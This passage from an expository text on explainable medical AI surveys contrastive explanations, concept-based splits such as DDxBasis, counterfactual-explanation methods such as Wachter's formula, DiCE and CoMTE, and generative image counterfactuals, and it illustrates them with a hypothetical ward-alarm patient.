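The first term pushes the margin below zero, which changes the prediction, and has no further effect once the rival class leads by a chosen amount. The next two keep the addition small and limit it to a few features. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce typical inputs and reproduces unusual ones poorly. The researchers drop this term when they have too little data to train an autoencoder. The search for a pertinent positive instead removes as much of the input as possible while keeping the original class ahead.

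Dhurandhar and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, company invoices and brain scans. For the invoices, experts judged the explanations of 45 cases that a network had rated as low, medium or high risk, and accepted about 90% of the pertinent positives and 95% of the pertinent negatives. Two attribution methods scored 87% and 88% on the positives, a difference of only one or two invoices, so the experiment is weak evidence about which method finds better positives. The attribution methods produced nothing comparable to the negatives.

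The results on the medical data were weaker. The network used connections between brain regions to distinguish 147 people with autism from 146 without it, and it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The explanations for ten people agreed with earlier research on autism, for example by pointing to weaker connections in a group of brain regions that is active at rest. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the explanations accurately describe the model, which was wrong in about four cases out of ten.

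The algorithm also picks the foil itself. One medium-risk invoice was closer to high risk than to low risk, so its explanation described what would have made it high risk. A doctor with a particular rival diagnosis in mind needs a search aimed at that diagnosis. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) does this with three disease types, looking for the smallest change in a patient's test results that turns type 2 into type 0 specifically, rather than into any other type. In its example, the heart rate would have to be low and the blood pressure low or normal. A footnote points out that there is no difference between changing the answer to a specific alternative and changing it to any other when only two answers are possible.

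Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that pertinent negatives are most useful when two classes are close, as flu and pneumonia are, because very different classes differ in too many ways to list. It is also unclear what "absent" means for a measurement such as blood pressure, which every patient has. For continuous data, Dhurandhar and colleagues propose treating the most common value as the absence of a signal, which again means choosing a baseline. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, and uses existing, faster methods for counterfactuals.

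### Contrastive statements about deaths in schizophrenia

A more direct approach is to edit a patient's record, watch what the model does and write the result as a sentence. *A class-contrastive human-interpretable machine learning approach to predict mortality* applied this to the records of 1,706 people with schizophrenia in and around Cambridge, England, to predict who would die during the years the records covered. Its machine learning model had an AUC of 0.80, against 0.68 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

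For every patient in the test data, the researchers changed yes-or-no entries, such as a diagnosis or a type of drug, to the opposite value, first one at a time and then in pairs. They coloured a large grid by how much the predicted risk changed and wrote statements based on what they saw. One statement was that a patient is at high risk because they have both dementia in Alzheimer's disease and cardiovascular disease, and that the risk would be much lower without both.

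A doctor can read that in seconds but has reasons not to act on it. The method can only switch categories, so the statements never include age, although age is one of the model's inputs. The results also depended on how the researchers happened to divide the data. With one division, newer antipsychotic drugs were associated with a lower predicted risk of death for some patients, and with another, a higher one.

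Banerjee (2024), in *Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models*, extended the method to three entries at a time, and the statements became stranger. One attributed a patient's low predicted risk to a history of self-harm and antipsychotic use. Only 11 patients had that history, and one of them had died. Another linked a higher risk to having respiratory disease, blood pressure drugs and certain personal risk factors, a combination that no patient in the data had.

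Banerjee investigated a similar pattern, in which a past suicide attempt combined with newer antipsychotics was associated with lower mortality. Deleting the 539 surviving patients who had both and refitting the model made the apparent protection disappear. This explains little, because any characteristic will look more dangerous if only survivors who have it are removed. Banerjee suggests that these patients may have received very good care after the attempt, which later studies would have to check. If so, the model was right about the risk under existing care, and a doctor who took the association as reassurance and offered less care would make a serious mistake.

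Banerjee describes the approach as a way of generating hypotheses, "rather than an aid for decision making for clinicians", and the earlier study also warns against using its data to alter clinical practice. This caution seems right, because trying every combination of three entries produces a great many comparisons. Banerjee did not correct for them, so some striking sentences will appear by chance.

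### DDxBasis, an exact split for medical images

Images are harder to explain this way, because a pixel is not a finding. A network that diagnoses skin lesions has a score for each diagnosis and therefore a margin, but none of its internal numbers need correspond to anything like a bitten tongue. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, try to supply that missing layer of findings. (DDx is short for differential diagnosis, the process of weighing up the conditions that could account for a patient's symptoms.)

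They start from DINOv3, a large network trained on ordinary photographs, and leave it unchanged. On top of it they train 144 small units called concepts. Each concept picks out a region of the image and produces a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly its pattern is present there. For each diagnosis, the model multiplies each concept's number by its weight for that diagnosis and adds up the results, as the collapse model does. A concept with a presence of 0.8 and weights of 2.0 for melanoma and 0.5 for a mole would add 1.6 to the melanoma score and 0.4 to the mole score, which adds 1.2 to the margin.

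144 overlapping concepts are too many for a person to weigh up, so a second step sorts them into four to six axes. Each axis has two poles that favour different groups of diagnoses. One of the skin axes separates melanoma and moles from benign and actinic keratoses, which are rough patches that come from a different type of skin cell. The sorting may divide a concept between poles, but its shares always add up to one, so no evidence is lost. The axes' contributions, together with a fixed starting score for each diagnosis, add up exactly to the margin.

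The training also pushes the axes to be distinct, to contribute similar amounts to the decisions overall, and to come out the same when the researchers repeat the training from a different random start. On skin images, the worst-matched axis had a correlation of 0.83 between runs with the term that enforces this agreement and 0.19 without it.

This structure did not reduce accuracy. The table compares DDxBasis with the best published results for each dataset and with a linear probe, the simplest way to read a diagnosis from the same unchanged network. Accuracy is averaged over the diagnoses, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The chest figures are AUCs in percent because one X-ray can show several findings.

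| Images | Classes | DDxBasis | Linear probe | Best published | Axes per typical decision (concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.3–87.5 | 2.0 (26) |
| Blood cells, stained | 8 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 98.9–99.0 | 1.7 (21) |
| White blood cells, unstained | 5 | 78.6 | 62.5 | none | 1.0 (20) |
| Bone marrow cells | 21 | 80.6 | 59.4 | 71.4–75.7 | 2.7 (27) |
| Chest X-rays | 14 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 82.3–84.4 | 1.0 (15) |

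The published results come from different test procedures, so the comparison is approximate. The stained blood and bone marrow datasets also lack patient identifiers, so Huang and colleagues had to split them by image. Cells from one patient could therefore be in both the training and the test data, which usually makes a model score higher than it would on new patients.

The last column counts the axes needed to cover 80% of the evidence in favour of the chosen diagnosis. On every dataset, at least 89.5% of decisions needed three axes or fewer. A doctor could take in an explanation that short, but it would omit the rest of the favourable evidence and any evidence against the diagnosis unless the display added it.

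### Whether the axes mean anything to a doctor

Huang and colleagues name the axes afterwards, using other models trained on medical images and text. These models score a fixed list of clinical terms against the images at each pole, and a term is kept only if it passes a statistical test on separate images. On the stained blood cells, one axis put five stages of a maturing white blood cell in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87), although the training labels had merged the five into two. On skin, the researchers could check five names against structures that dermatologists had marked on 2,590 lesions, and four of the names matched. But the lesions' positions on the six skin axes predicted those structures with an average AUC of only 0.69, compared with 0.58 from the diagnosis alone.

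The name of an axis can also fail to explain the choice the doctor asked about. When the model mistook moles for melanoma, the deciding axis in 133 of 134 cases was "melanocytic vs keratinocytic". Moles and melanoma are both at the melanocytic end because both grow from pigment cells. By Lipton's difference condition, a property the two diagnoses share cannot explain why the model chose one over the other. The axis must be measuring something finer, possibly the pigment patterns that also vary along it. Its share of the margin would then be exact, but its name would mislead the reader.

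### Explanations that leave a residual

Many other methods describe a network's decision with a short list of concepts and leave a residual that the concepts do not account for. One of these, PCBM-h, came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis on chest X-rays, but its residual accounted for between 35% and 79% of the margin. If 60% of the collapse patient's 3.5 margin were residual, the explanation would account for 1.4 and leave 2.1 unexplained. It might list the bitten tongue but omit whatever had decided the prediction.

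Huang and colleagues also compared their axes with 19 other ways of condensing the same 144 skin concepts into six dimensions. Ten of those methods, which sort the concepts into groups, split the margin exactly, as DDxBasis did, but one group could account for up to half of each decision. Methods that build new dimensions were often better balanced but left part of the margin unexplained, and the worst of them accounted for only half of it. DDxBasis was exact and well balanced, though its poles were less coherent than those of the simple groupings. Because the comparison scored the axes largely on properties that DDxBasis had been trained to have, it is good evidence that the training worked but doesn't show which axes a doctor would find clearer.

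### The green dot and the X-ray view

An exact split is useful for finding shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease, because it leaves no residual that could contain a shortcut's effect. Huang and colleagues added a shortcut to the skin training data by drawing a green dot on 90% of the melanoma images and 5% of the others. The model learned to use the dot, and its accuracy fell by 25.1 points on test images where the dot was on the other lesions instead.

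The dot's influence was spread over 12 concepts, but one pole of a single axis held 83% of the evidence the dot added for melanoma. A naming model ranked "a green dot" first for that pole, ahead of every clinical term. Removing that axis raised accuracy on the reversed images from 58.1% to 78.0%, whereas removing the best of the other axes lowered it by 1.2 points. The pattern was the same for a weaker shortcut, with a smaller dot on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, and accuracy rose by 5.2 points. Removing the axis did not fully repair the model, since a model trained without dots scored 84.9% on the reversed images.

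The researchers knew to look for the dots. They found the axis by comparing each image with and without its dot, and their list of possible names included dots of six colours. The experiment shows that a planted shortcut is concentrated in one place and can be removed there, but not that someone who didn't know about it would notice it.

The second test involved a shortcut already in the data, the direction of the X-ray beam. In a standard chest X-ray the beam passes from back to front, but patients too ill to stand often have theirs taken in bed, from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. The direction is therefore a clue to how ill a patient is, even without looking at the lungs. Two of the six chest axes tracked beam direction.

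To find out whether the model relied on the view, the researchers tested how well it distinguished patients with a finding from patients without it. The AUC was 0.88 when the finding was more common in the affected patient's view than in the other patient's, and 0.66 when it was less common. The gap of 0.225 was far above the researchers' preset limit of 0.05. They ran the same test on three other suspicious cues: rotated films, crowded bone marrow images, and whether a surgeon had cut out the skin lesion. All three gaps were below the limit, although rotation came close at 0.046.

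Huang and colleagues did not try to remove the reliance on view, which they say would take better data and retraining. Instead, their displays mark axes that may be shortcuts. For a doctor reading a bedside X-ray, that mark may be the most useful part of the explanation, since it shows which part of the margin could come from how the film was taken.

They also acknowledge that no blinded clinicians have checked the axis names, and that an axis may not represent a single clinical variable. If an explanation attributes 1.2 of the margin to "pleural fluid", the 1.2 is exact, but another model supplied the label.

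## Finding the smallest change to a patient's record that changes the prediction

Dividing up a score shows what produced the ward patient's 60%, but a doctor may also want to know how different the patient would have to be for the alarm not to go off. A counterfactual explanation gives a changed version of the record that the same model would have scored below the threshold. A doctor could find one by trial and error for a three-term formula, but a network with dozens of inputs needs an automatic search. Many different records would score below the threshold, so the search also needs a rule for choosing between them.

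### Wachter's formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the rule that most later methods adapt. They were writing about European data protection law, and wanted an explanation that people affected by an automated decision could use without understanding the model's internal logic. Their program searches for the changed record that makes this sum as small as possible:

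λ × (model's output − target output)² + distance from the real record

The first part is a penalty for missing the target, which for the ward patient would be a risk just under 30%. The program gradually raises λ, the weight on this penalty, until the output is close enough to the target. The second part keeps the changed record near the real one. Training a network uses the same kind of optimisation, except that here the program adjusts the patient's record instead of the model.

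The distance adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by that input's typical spread:

distance = sum of |real value − changed value| ÷ spread

Without dividing by the spread, a change of 1 would count the same for lactate, where it is large, as for age, where it is trivial. The spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the patients' distances from the median value. A few extreme patients hardly affect it.

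Suppose the spread among patients on the ward is 0.5 for lactate, 3 for breathing rate and 12 for age. The real patient is 80, with a lactate of 4.0 and a breathing rate of 28.

| Changed record | Predicted risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age 48 | 29.3% | 2.7 |
| Breathing rate 19 | 27.9% | 3.0 |
| Lactate 1.5 | 29.9% | 5.0 |
| Lactate 3.0 and breathing rate 23 | 29.9% | 3.7 |
| Lactate 3.7, breathing rate 24.6 and age 65 | 29.7% | 3.0 |

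The nearest patient who would not set off the alarm is 32 years younger, which is correct by the formula but does not help the doctor. Age gives the shortest distance because changing it by one spread lowers the log-odds by 0.48, compared with 0.45 for breathing rate and 0.25 for lactate. Because age leads only narrowly, the explanation for one patient depends partly on who else is in the data. In a hospital where patients' ages vary less, with a spread of 10 years, the distance for age would be 3.2, and the nearest patient would instead have a breathing rate of 19.

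The result also depends on how the program adds up the changes. If it squared each scaled change, one large change would count for more than several small ones, and the winner would be close to the last row of the table, which alters all three inputs. Wachter and colleagues show this effect with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With squared, unscaled changes and race limited to its two codes, the program produced impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the formula above, it left the grade average alone and changed the exam score. It also changed the race of the Black students, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

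Their medical example is a small network that estimates diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs. The program looked for changes to the inputs that would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5 and reported the result in a sentence. One woman would have scored 0.51 with a two-hour insulin level of 154.3. Another would have needed changes to both her insulin and her glucose levels. These sentences are easy to read, but they leave out the woman's actual insulin level, so the first woman cannot tell from the sentence whether 154.3 is higher or lower than her own.

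The formula treats the inputs as independent, as if lactate could fall while everything else stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because counterfactuals can be used to check the data for mistakes, and a mistake can affect one value alone. For example, a nurse who reads that a lactate of 1.5 would have prevented the alarm, and knows that the patient's last three results were about 1.4, has an obvious reason to repeat the test. They also argue that accurate causal models are hard to build, but accept that a medical professional choosing an intervention may need one.

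### What makes one counterfactual better than another

The age-48 record passes the most basic test, validity, because the model predicts a risk below 30% for it. A record with a breathing rate of 20 would fail, because its predicted risk is 31%. Researchers also measure the validity of a whole method, which is the share of its proposed records that change the output.

Proximity is how close the changed record is to the real one, and sparsity is how few inputs change. The two measures can rank the same changes differently. The last row of the table is as close to the patient's real record as the breathing-rate row, but it changes three inputs instead of one.

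A change is plausible if the resulting record could belong to a real patient, and actionable if someone could bring the change about. An ill 48-year-old with a lactate of 4.0 is plausible, but nobody can change this patient's age to 48. Doctors can often lower a fast breathing rate, though doing so may not help the patient. A program can check validity, proximity and sparsity using only the model and the record. Checking plausibility also requires data about other patients, and checking actionability also requires medical knowledge.

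Diversity measures how much the counterfactuals in a set differ from each other. A doctor learns little more from breathing rates of 19, 18 and 17 than from 19 alone, while a breathing rate of 19 and a lactate of 1.5 are two different changes that would each have avoided the alarm.

### How DiCE and its successors build in these criteria

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, turned several of the criteria into a widely used program called DiCE. It searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and minimises:

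average penalty + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

For two counterfactuals, the diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them, averaged over the inputs. Two identical records score 0. In the ward example, a counterfactual that sets the breathing rate to 19 and one that sets it to 18 score 0.19 together. Replacing the second with one that sets lactate to 1.5 raises the score to 0.93. For larger sets, DiCE puts the similarity of every pair in a table and uses the table's determinant as the diversity. The defaults are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, which Mothilal and colleagues chose by trying different values.

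DiCE also uses a different penalty. Wachter's squared penalty pulls the output towards an exact target, and a target of 0 or 1 forces larger changes than are needed to cross the threshold. DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the log-odds is at least 1 beyond the 50% threshold. If the goal is a low-risk prediction, that means a predicted risk of about 27% or less. A hospital with a 30% threshold would need to shift the penalty to keep the same margin.

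To make the result sparse, DiCE restores small changes to their original values after the search, as long as the prediction stays changed. If the search returned a breathing rate of 18 and a lactate of 3.8, DiCE could put the lactate back to 4.0, because a breathing rate of 18 alone gives 25%. To keep the changes actionable, the user can hold some inputs constant and set an allowed range for others. With age held constant, the nearest counterfactual for the ward patient is a breathing rate of 19.

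Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on models of income, credit, loans and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, and on one loan dataset they were up to eleven times as diverse as those of simpler methods. They were also further from the original record, because a more varied set has to be more spread out. Valid counterfactuals can be harder to find for medical data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) ran DiCE under five settings on each of four datasets. On the three income and loan datasets, at least 96% of the counterfactuals were valid under every setting. On hospital triage records, the share ranged from 68% to 99%.

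Ranges and fixed inputs do not guarantee plausibility, because they check each value separately. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, give the example of a pregnant man, where each entry is allowed but the combination is impossible. Their method, DANCE, learns how inputs depend on each other or takes the rules from an expert, then penalises records that break them. If an expert specified that each extra unit of lactate goes with two extra breaths a minute, the ward patient's counterfactual could no longer change lactate alone. It would become a lactate of 2.4 with a breathing rate of 24.8, giving a risk of 29%. Bobek and colleagues tested DANCE on 140 public datasets and on marketing emails, where it was competitive with or better than existing methods. They did not show that its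 rules are right for any hospital, and a wrong rule would exclude records that real patients have.

Another approach is to change the model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals during training and penalise the model when they look unlike real examples of the target class. A developer can also mark inputs as unchangeable, which makes the model less sensitive to them. Counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, and valid ones that left the marked inputs unchanged needed 19% less change on average. Less reliance on age may be welcome in a loan model, but age helps predict which hospital patients will deteriorate, so a developer using this method on a ward would have to check that the probabilities were still accurate for the oldest patients.

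### Why the nearest counterfactual is fragile

Changing the ward patient's lactate to 1.5 lowers the predicted risk from 59.9% to 29.9%, just below the alarm threshold. Suppose the hospital retrains the model and the weight for breathing rate moves from 0.150 to 0.151. The risk for the patient's actual record rises only slightly, to 60.5%, but the risk for the changed record rises to 30.5%, which would set off the alarm. This is a general problem because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as it crosses the threshold.

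In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent in Interventions*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) adopt a classification of four kinds of small change that a counterfactual should be robust to. The first is retraining the model. The second is switching to another model that performs equally well. The third is carrying out the suggested change inexactly, as when treatment lowers the lactate to 1.6 instead of 1.5, which leaves the risk at 31%. The fourth is a small difference in the starting record, since two nearly identical patients should get similar explanations.

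Retraining matters more the longer an explanation has to stay valid. A loan applicant may spend months saving the amount an explanation specified, and *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a bank that has slightly retrained its model in the meantime and still rejects the application. Retraining matters less for a doctor on a ward, who reads the explanation within minutes, than for an outpatient who has a year to reach a target weight. Rival models are a problem even on the ward, because the choice between them may be arbitrary and, as with the heart-disease predictions in England, can shift one patient's risk considerably. A counterfactual just below the threshold could therefore easily hold for one model and fail for another.

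One remedy is to add a safety margin by aiming for a prediction below the threshold. To reach 20%, the ward patient would need a breathing rate of 16, a lactate of 0.4 or an age of 35. A breathing rate of 16 is normal, though further from the real record than 19. A lactate of 0.4 is below the usual range, so the safety margin makes that counterfactual less plausible.

Choosing the margin in a principled way requires some idea of how the model might change. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* uses a group of models and accepts a counterfactual only if their average probability for the target outcome is above a chosen level. Raising that level gives a larger margin without retraining. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other approaches. Some protect against a set range of changes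 to the model's parameters. Another, for models made of many decision trees, guarantees a stated probability that the counterfactual will still work after retraining.

These methods are designed for different changes to the model. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones under the same changes and concluded that the published robustness scores are not comparable. A robustness score also means little without the distance between the patient's record and the counterfactual, and the share of people for whom the method finds a counterfactual. A method could score well by explaining only the easy cases, or by proposing counterfactuals so far from the patient's record that no retrained model would give them a different prediction.

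### Choosing among many valid counterfactuals

Even with age fixed, the ward patient has endless valid counterfactuals, because any combination of lower lactate and slower breathing that reduces the log-odds by 1.25 will do. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods for finding counterfactuals on 18 datasets, using the same models, data splits and measures throughout. It scored plausibility with a separate model trained to estimate how common a given record is.

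No method was best on every measure. Among those that explain one record at a time, CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, but they were often unlike common records. DiCE changed the fewest inputs. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use a model of realistic data in their search, produced counterfactuals that were almost always valid and among the most plausible. They also ranked second and third for closeness, so they are sensible to try first, though they changed more inputs than DiCE. CEGP was the slowest, averaging almost eight minutes, while Wachter's method took less than a second.

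Furman and colleagues also tested methods that look for a single change that works for everyone. One of them, AReS, was valid for only 17% of people in a dataset on incomes. A single change doesn't work for every patient in the ward model either. Lowering lactate by 2.5 prevents the alarm for the patient at 60%, but a patient at 80% would still be at 53%, which is high enough to trigger it.

The benchmark provides little evidence about medical use. Its only medical dataset covers 442 people with diabetes, and the outcome is a measure of how far the disease progressed over a year. For outcomes measured on a scale, the benchmark required every method to raise the prediction by a fifth of the full range. The counterfactuals therefore showed which changes to a patient's record would make the model predict worse disease, which tests the search but isn't what a patient would want to know.

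The measures may also miss what people care about. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) gave 20 crowdworkers 20 rejected loan applications, each with two alternative sets of changes that would have got it approved. Participants preferred the closer option 63.81% of the time and the one with fewer changes about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 63.81% does not show how often people prefer the closer option in general, because the researchers deliberately picked difficult pairs, in which one option was closer by the ordinary measure and the other was closer when they weighted each input by how hard they thought it was to change.

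Participants mostly disagreed with the researchers' weights, and with each other. One thought education was the hardest to change, and another thought the credit score was. People also rejected any change beyond a personal limit, and sometimes picked an option only because the other was unacceptable. In a second study, with 41 people over two days, Choudhury and colleagues estimated each person's weights and limits, and could then predict their choices with 84.37% accuracy. Neither study involved patients, but one patient might rather take another tablet than give up salt, and another might prefer the opposite.

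Personal weights are useful when someone will act on the counterfactual. The effort of each change matters less to a doctor who only wants to know why an alarm went off. If that doctor has not yet seen the blood result, the lactate counterfactual is the most informative, even though its distance is the largest of the three single changes.

Showing only one counterfactual can also mislead. Wachter and colleagues warn that an input can matter to a decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. "The alarm would not have gone off at a breathing rate of 19" is true, but a doctor could take it to mean that lactate did not matter, when a lactate of 1.5 would also have prevented the alarm. Showing two or three different counterfactuals makes this mistake less likely, although seeing three did not raise the success rate in Forrest and colleagues' loan experiment.

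The display should also show how the program chose its examples, including which inputs it held fixed and the target risk. These settings should be the same for every patient. Mothilal and colleagues point out that giving people counterfactuals made with different settings seems problematic, and on a ward it would make two patients' explanations impossible to compare.

### Records that change over time

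Hospital data often consist of long series, such as a heart rate measured every minute. A search that can alter each reading separately may produce a jagged line that no monitor would record. One solution is to use readings from another patient. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a method, later known as CoMTE, for finding faults in supercomputers, where one sample can contain 199 series.

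CoMTE searches the training data for examples that the model correctly puts in the target class, and picks those most similar to the case being explained. It then uses one of these examples as a donor and replaces whole time series in the case with the donor's. It tries each series, keeps the replacement that raises the probability of the target class most, and repeats until that probability reaches 95%. Ates and colleagues aim for about three replacements, because people can take in an explanation of that length. Using only one donor guarantees that an answer exists, since replacing every series would turn the case into the donor, which the model already puts in the target class.

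On a ward, the explanation might read, "with this other patient's breathing and blood pressure over the past day, the model would not have predicted deterioration." Each series comes from a real patient, but the combination might never occur in one body. For example, the donor's steady blood pressure could be paired with the patient's own racing heart. Ates and colleagues did not test the method on patients. The 95% target also takes the record well past the threshold, which makes the explanation less fragile but less informative about how close the patient was to a different prediction.

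*From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues, 2025) uses data from real patients to explain a neural network that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles called leads. The network sorts ten-second recordings into five overlapping categories: normal, heart attack, hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), conduction disturbance, and changes in the part of the trace that follows each beat.

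The researchers chose 27 typical recordings in advance as donors. To explain a new ECG, the program takes the most similar donor from the target category and stretches or compresses it so that its heartbeats line up with the patient's. It then copies only the segments where the two differ most into the patient's ECG, starting with about 10% of the signal and adding more until the network's prediction changes. The researchers compared three versions of this method on 963 recordings.

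| Version | Share of the signal changed | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's whole recording | 98% | 100% |
| Only the stretches needed | 80% | 100% |
| Heartbeats lined up, then only the stretches needed | 78% | 81% |

Even the sparsest version replaces more than three-quarters of the patient's ECG, far too much to single out one abnormal feature. The first version has perfect validity only because it in effect shows the doctor someone else's ECG. Lining up the heartbeats makes the two traces easier to compare, but it reduced validity by an amount that depended heavily on the target category. Validity was 98.9% when the target was a heart attack, 68.1% when it was a normal ECG and 13.2% when it was hypertrophy. Only 23 hypertrophy recordings had been clear enough to serve as possible donors. The figure for normal ECGs is probably the most important, because a doctor will often want to know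 why a recording was not classified as normal.

Mozolewski and colleagues also interviewed three clinicians with 3 to more than 40 years of experience reading ECGs. All three preferred a single counterfactual with the important regions highlighted, and wanted to choose the alternative diagnosis themselves instead of seeing every possibility. They were concerned that some counterfactuals changed the wrong part of the ECG. For example, a counterfactual that turns a normal ECG into a heart attack should change the leads that face the damaged part of the heart, but some changed other leads. These counterfactuals are valid but implausible, and only someone who can read an ECG would notice. The clinicians also said that some unexpected highlights pointed to subtle features they might have missed. One suggested giving emergency departments a short reason why the ECG isn't normal, and giving specialist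 clinics several scenarios, because doctors there have to tell similar diseases apart. With only three informal interviews, the study can suggest a design but can't show that it works.

Noise can also invalidate counterfactuals. Chukwu and colleagues generated counterfactuals with CoMTE and three other methods for four public datasets, including small sets of ECGs, and then added random noise to the originals and the counterfactuals. On one ECG dataset, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods were still valid at a moderate level of noise, although the network still classified more than 65% of the original recordings correctly at three times that level. CoMTE's counterfactuals were the most robust, but that dataset has only one series per patient, so CoMTE had replaced the whole recording with another person's. Counterfactuals from one category to the other were also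 more robust than those in the reverse direction, so some patients would get more dependable explanations than others.

Chukwu and colleagues mainly object that these methods ignore the later effects of a change. They give the example of an app for people with type 2 diabetes. Eating less carbohydrate at one meal lowers blood glucose then, but also affects later readings, so a counterfactual that alters only one reading describes something that would not happen. They propose altering the series at one point, using a model to work out the effect on the rest, and then checking whether the prediction changes. This requires a model of how the patient's body responds, which a search on the prediction model alone does not provide. They also note that the purpose of a counterfactual matters, because a patient can decide to walk more but not to have a different ECG. An ECG counterfactual can therefore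 explain a diagnosis without being advice.

The ward patient's breathing rate shows the same difficulty. Suppose the last four hourly readings were 24, 26, 27 and 28. Changing only the last one to 19 prevents the alarm, but the changed record describes a patient whose breathing slowed by eight breaths a minute within an hour while the lactate stayed at 4.0. Comparing with the patient's own record from yesterday, if there is one, avoids this problem and needs no search.

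## Generating an altered medical image that changes the diagnosis

A counterfactual for a photograph or scan is another picture, such as the same mole in a slightly lighter brown, that the classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) would have diagnosed differently. In principle, a program could search for one as it would for a patient record, changing pixels instead of lactate and breathing rate. The search nearly always succeeds, but the picture it finds is useless to a doctor.

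### Why a pixel-by-pixel search fails

A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, which give the strength of red, green and blue in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results to get the log-odds of cancer. Cameras usually store 256 levels of each colour. If every number moves by one level in the direction that raises the log-odds, the total increase is 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or 5.9. That raises a predicted probability of cancer from 5% to 95%, and nobody could see the difference between the two pictures.

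When the changes to an image are tiny, a neural network behaves much like a sum, so many of them together can change the diagnosis. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeapFactual* that only a small fraction of possible pixel combinations are realistic images, so a search that puts too much weight on staying close to the original tends to produce an unrealistic one. The altered photograph changes the prediction and is extremely close to the original, but a dermatologist couldn't name any feature that had changed.

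Most methods therefore change the image only through a generative model, a network trained on many real images to produce similar ones.

### Encode, move, decode, compare

MoPaDi, a program for microscope images of cancer tissue, shows the usual procedure. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, describe four steps:

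1. An encoder network turns a small square of the tissue image into a list of 512 numbers that summarise its content.
2. The program works out which direction in this 512-number space raises the classifier's score for the other diagnosis, and moves the list that way in steps.
3. A decoder network turns each new list back into a picture. It also receives a noise version of the original square, which carries over the fine detail.
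4. A pathologist looks at the original and the altered pictures in sequence and notes what has appeared or disappeared.

MoPaDi's classifiers take the same 512 numbers as input, so the direction is easy to calculate. If a classifier takes the picture itself as input, the program has to decode each candidate and run the classifier on it. Many programs stop as soon as the prediction changes, but Žigutytė and colleagues moved every square by the same set of distances to keep the results comparable. In a test with two types of lung cancer, 98.8% of squares had switched type at one of the larger distances.

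Generators differ in how they learn to make images. An autoencoder compresses images and rebuilds them, so any detail lost in compression is also missing from the altered image. Gifsplanation, a chest X-ray method from 2021, used an autoencoder. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator together with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Much of the early work used GANs, including Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration (2019) and GANterfactual (2022). GANs are fast, but Žigutytė and colleagues consider them less stable to train than newer methods and their images lower in quality.

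A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image in many small steps. To edit a scan, the program turns it into noise and then removes the noise under a changed instruction. A flow-based model learns a smooth path between noise and images that a program can follow in either direction. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* that flow-based models suit editing better, because errors build up when a diffusion model turns an image into noise and back.

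RadCF, a flow-based generator, changes a stated attribute of an X-ray, such as the direction of the beam, rather than a classifier's prediction. A separate classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of RadCF's images and 95.7% of a diffusion model's. The edits should not have affected whether there was fluid around the lungs, but the separate classifier's reading of this matched the original patient in 72.6% of RadCF's images and 75.9% of the diffusion model's. Some of those mismatches may be the separate classifier's mistakes.

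### A heat map marks the place but not the feature

The usual explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the prediction. On a photograph of a mole, the map often highlights the mole, but a dermatologist can't tell whether the classifier responded to its colour, border or pigment pattern, because all three are in the same place. If the classifier responded to the lighting, no single region would stand out, because lighting affects the whole picture. Saliency maps can also stay nearly the same when researchers replace a network's weights with random ones, which suggests that the maps sometimes reflect edges in the picture more than the classifier's calculations.

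A counterfactual image shows the feature that changes the diagnosis. If the version of a mole classified as benign is paler and more uniform, and the program has changed nothing else, the classifier must have been using colour.

### An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers

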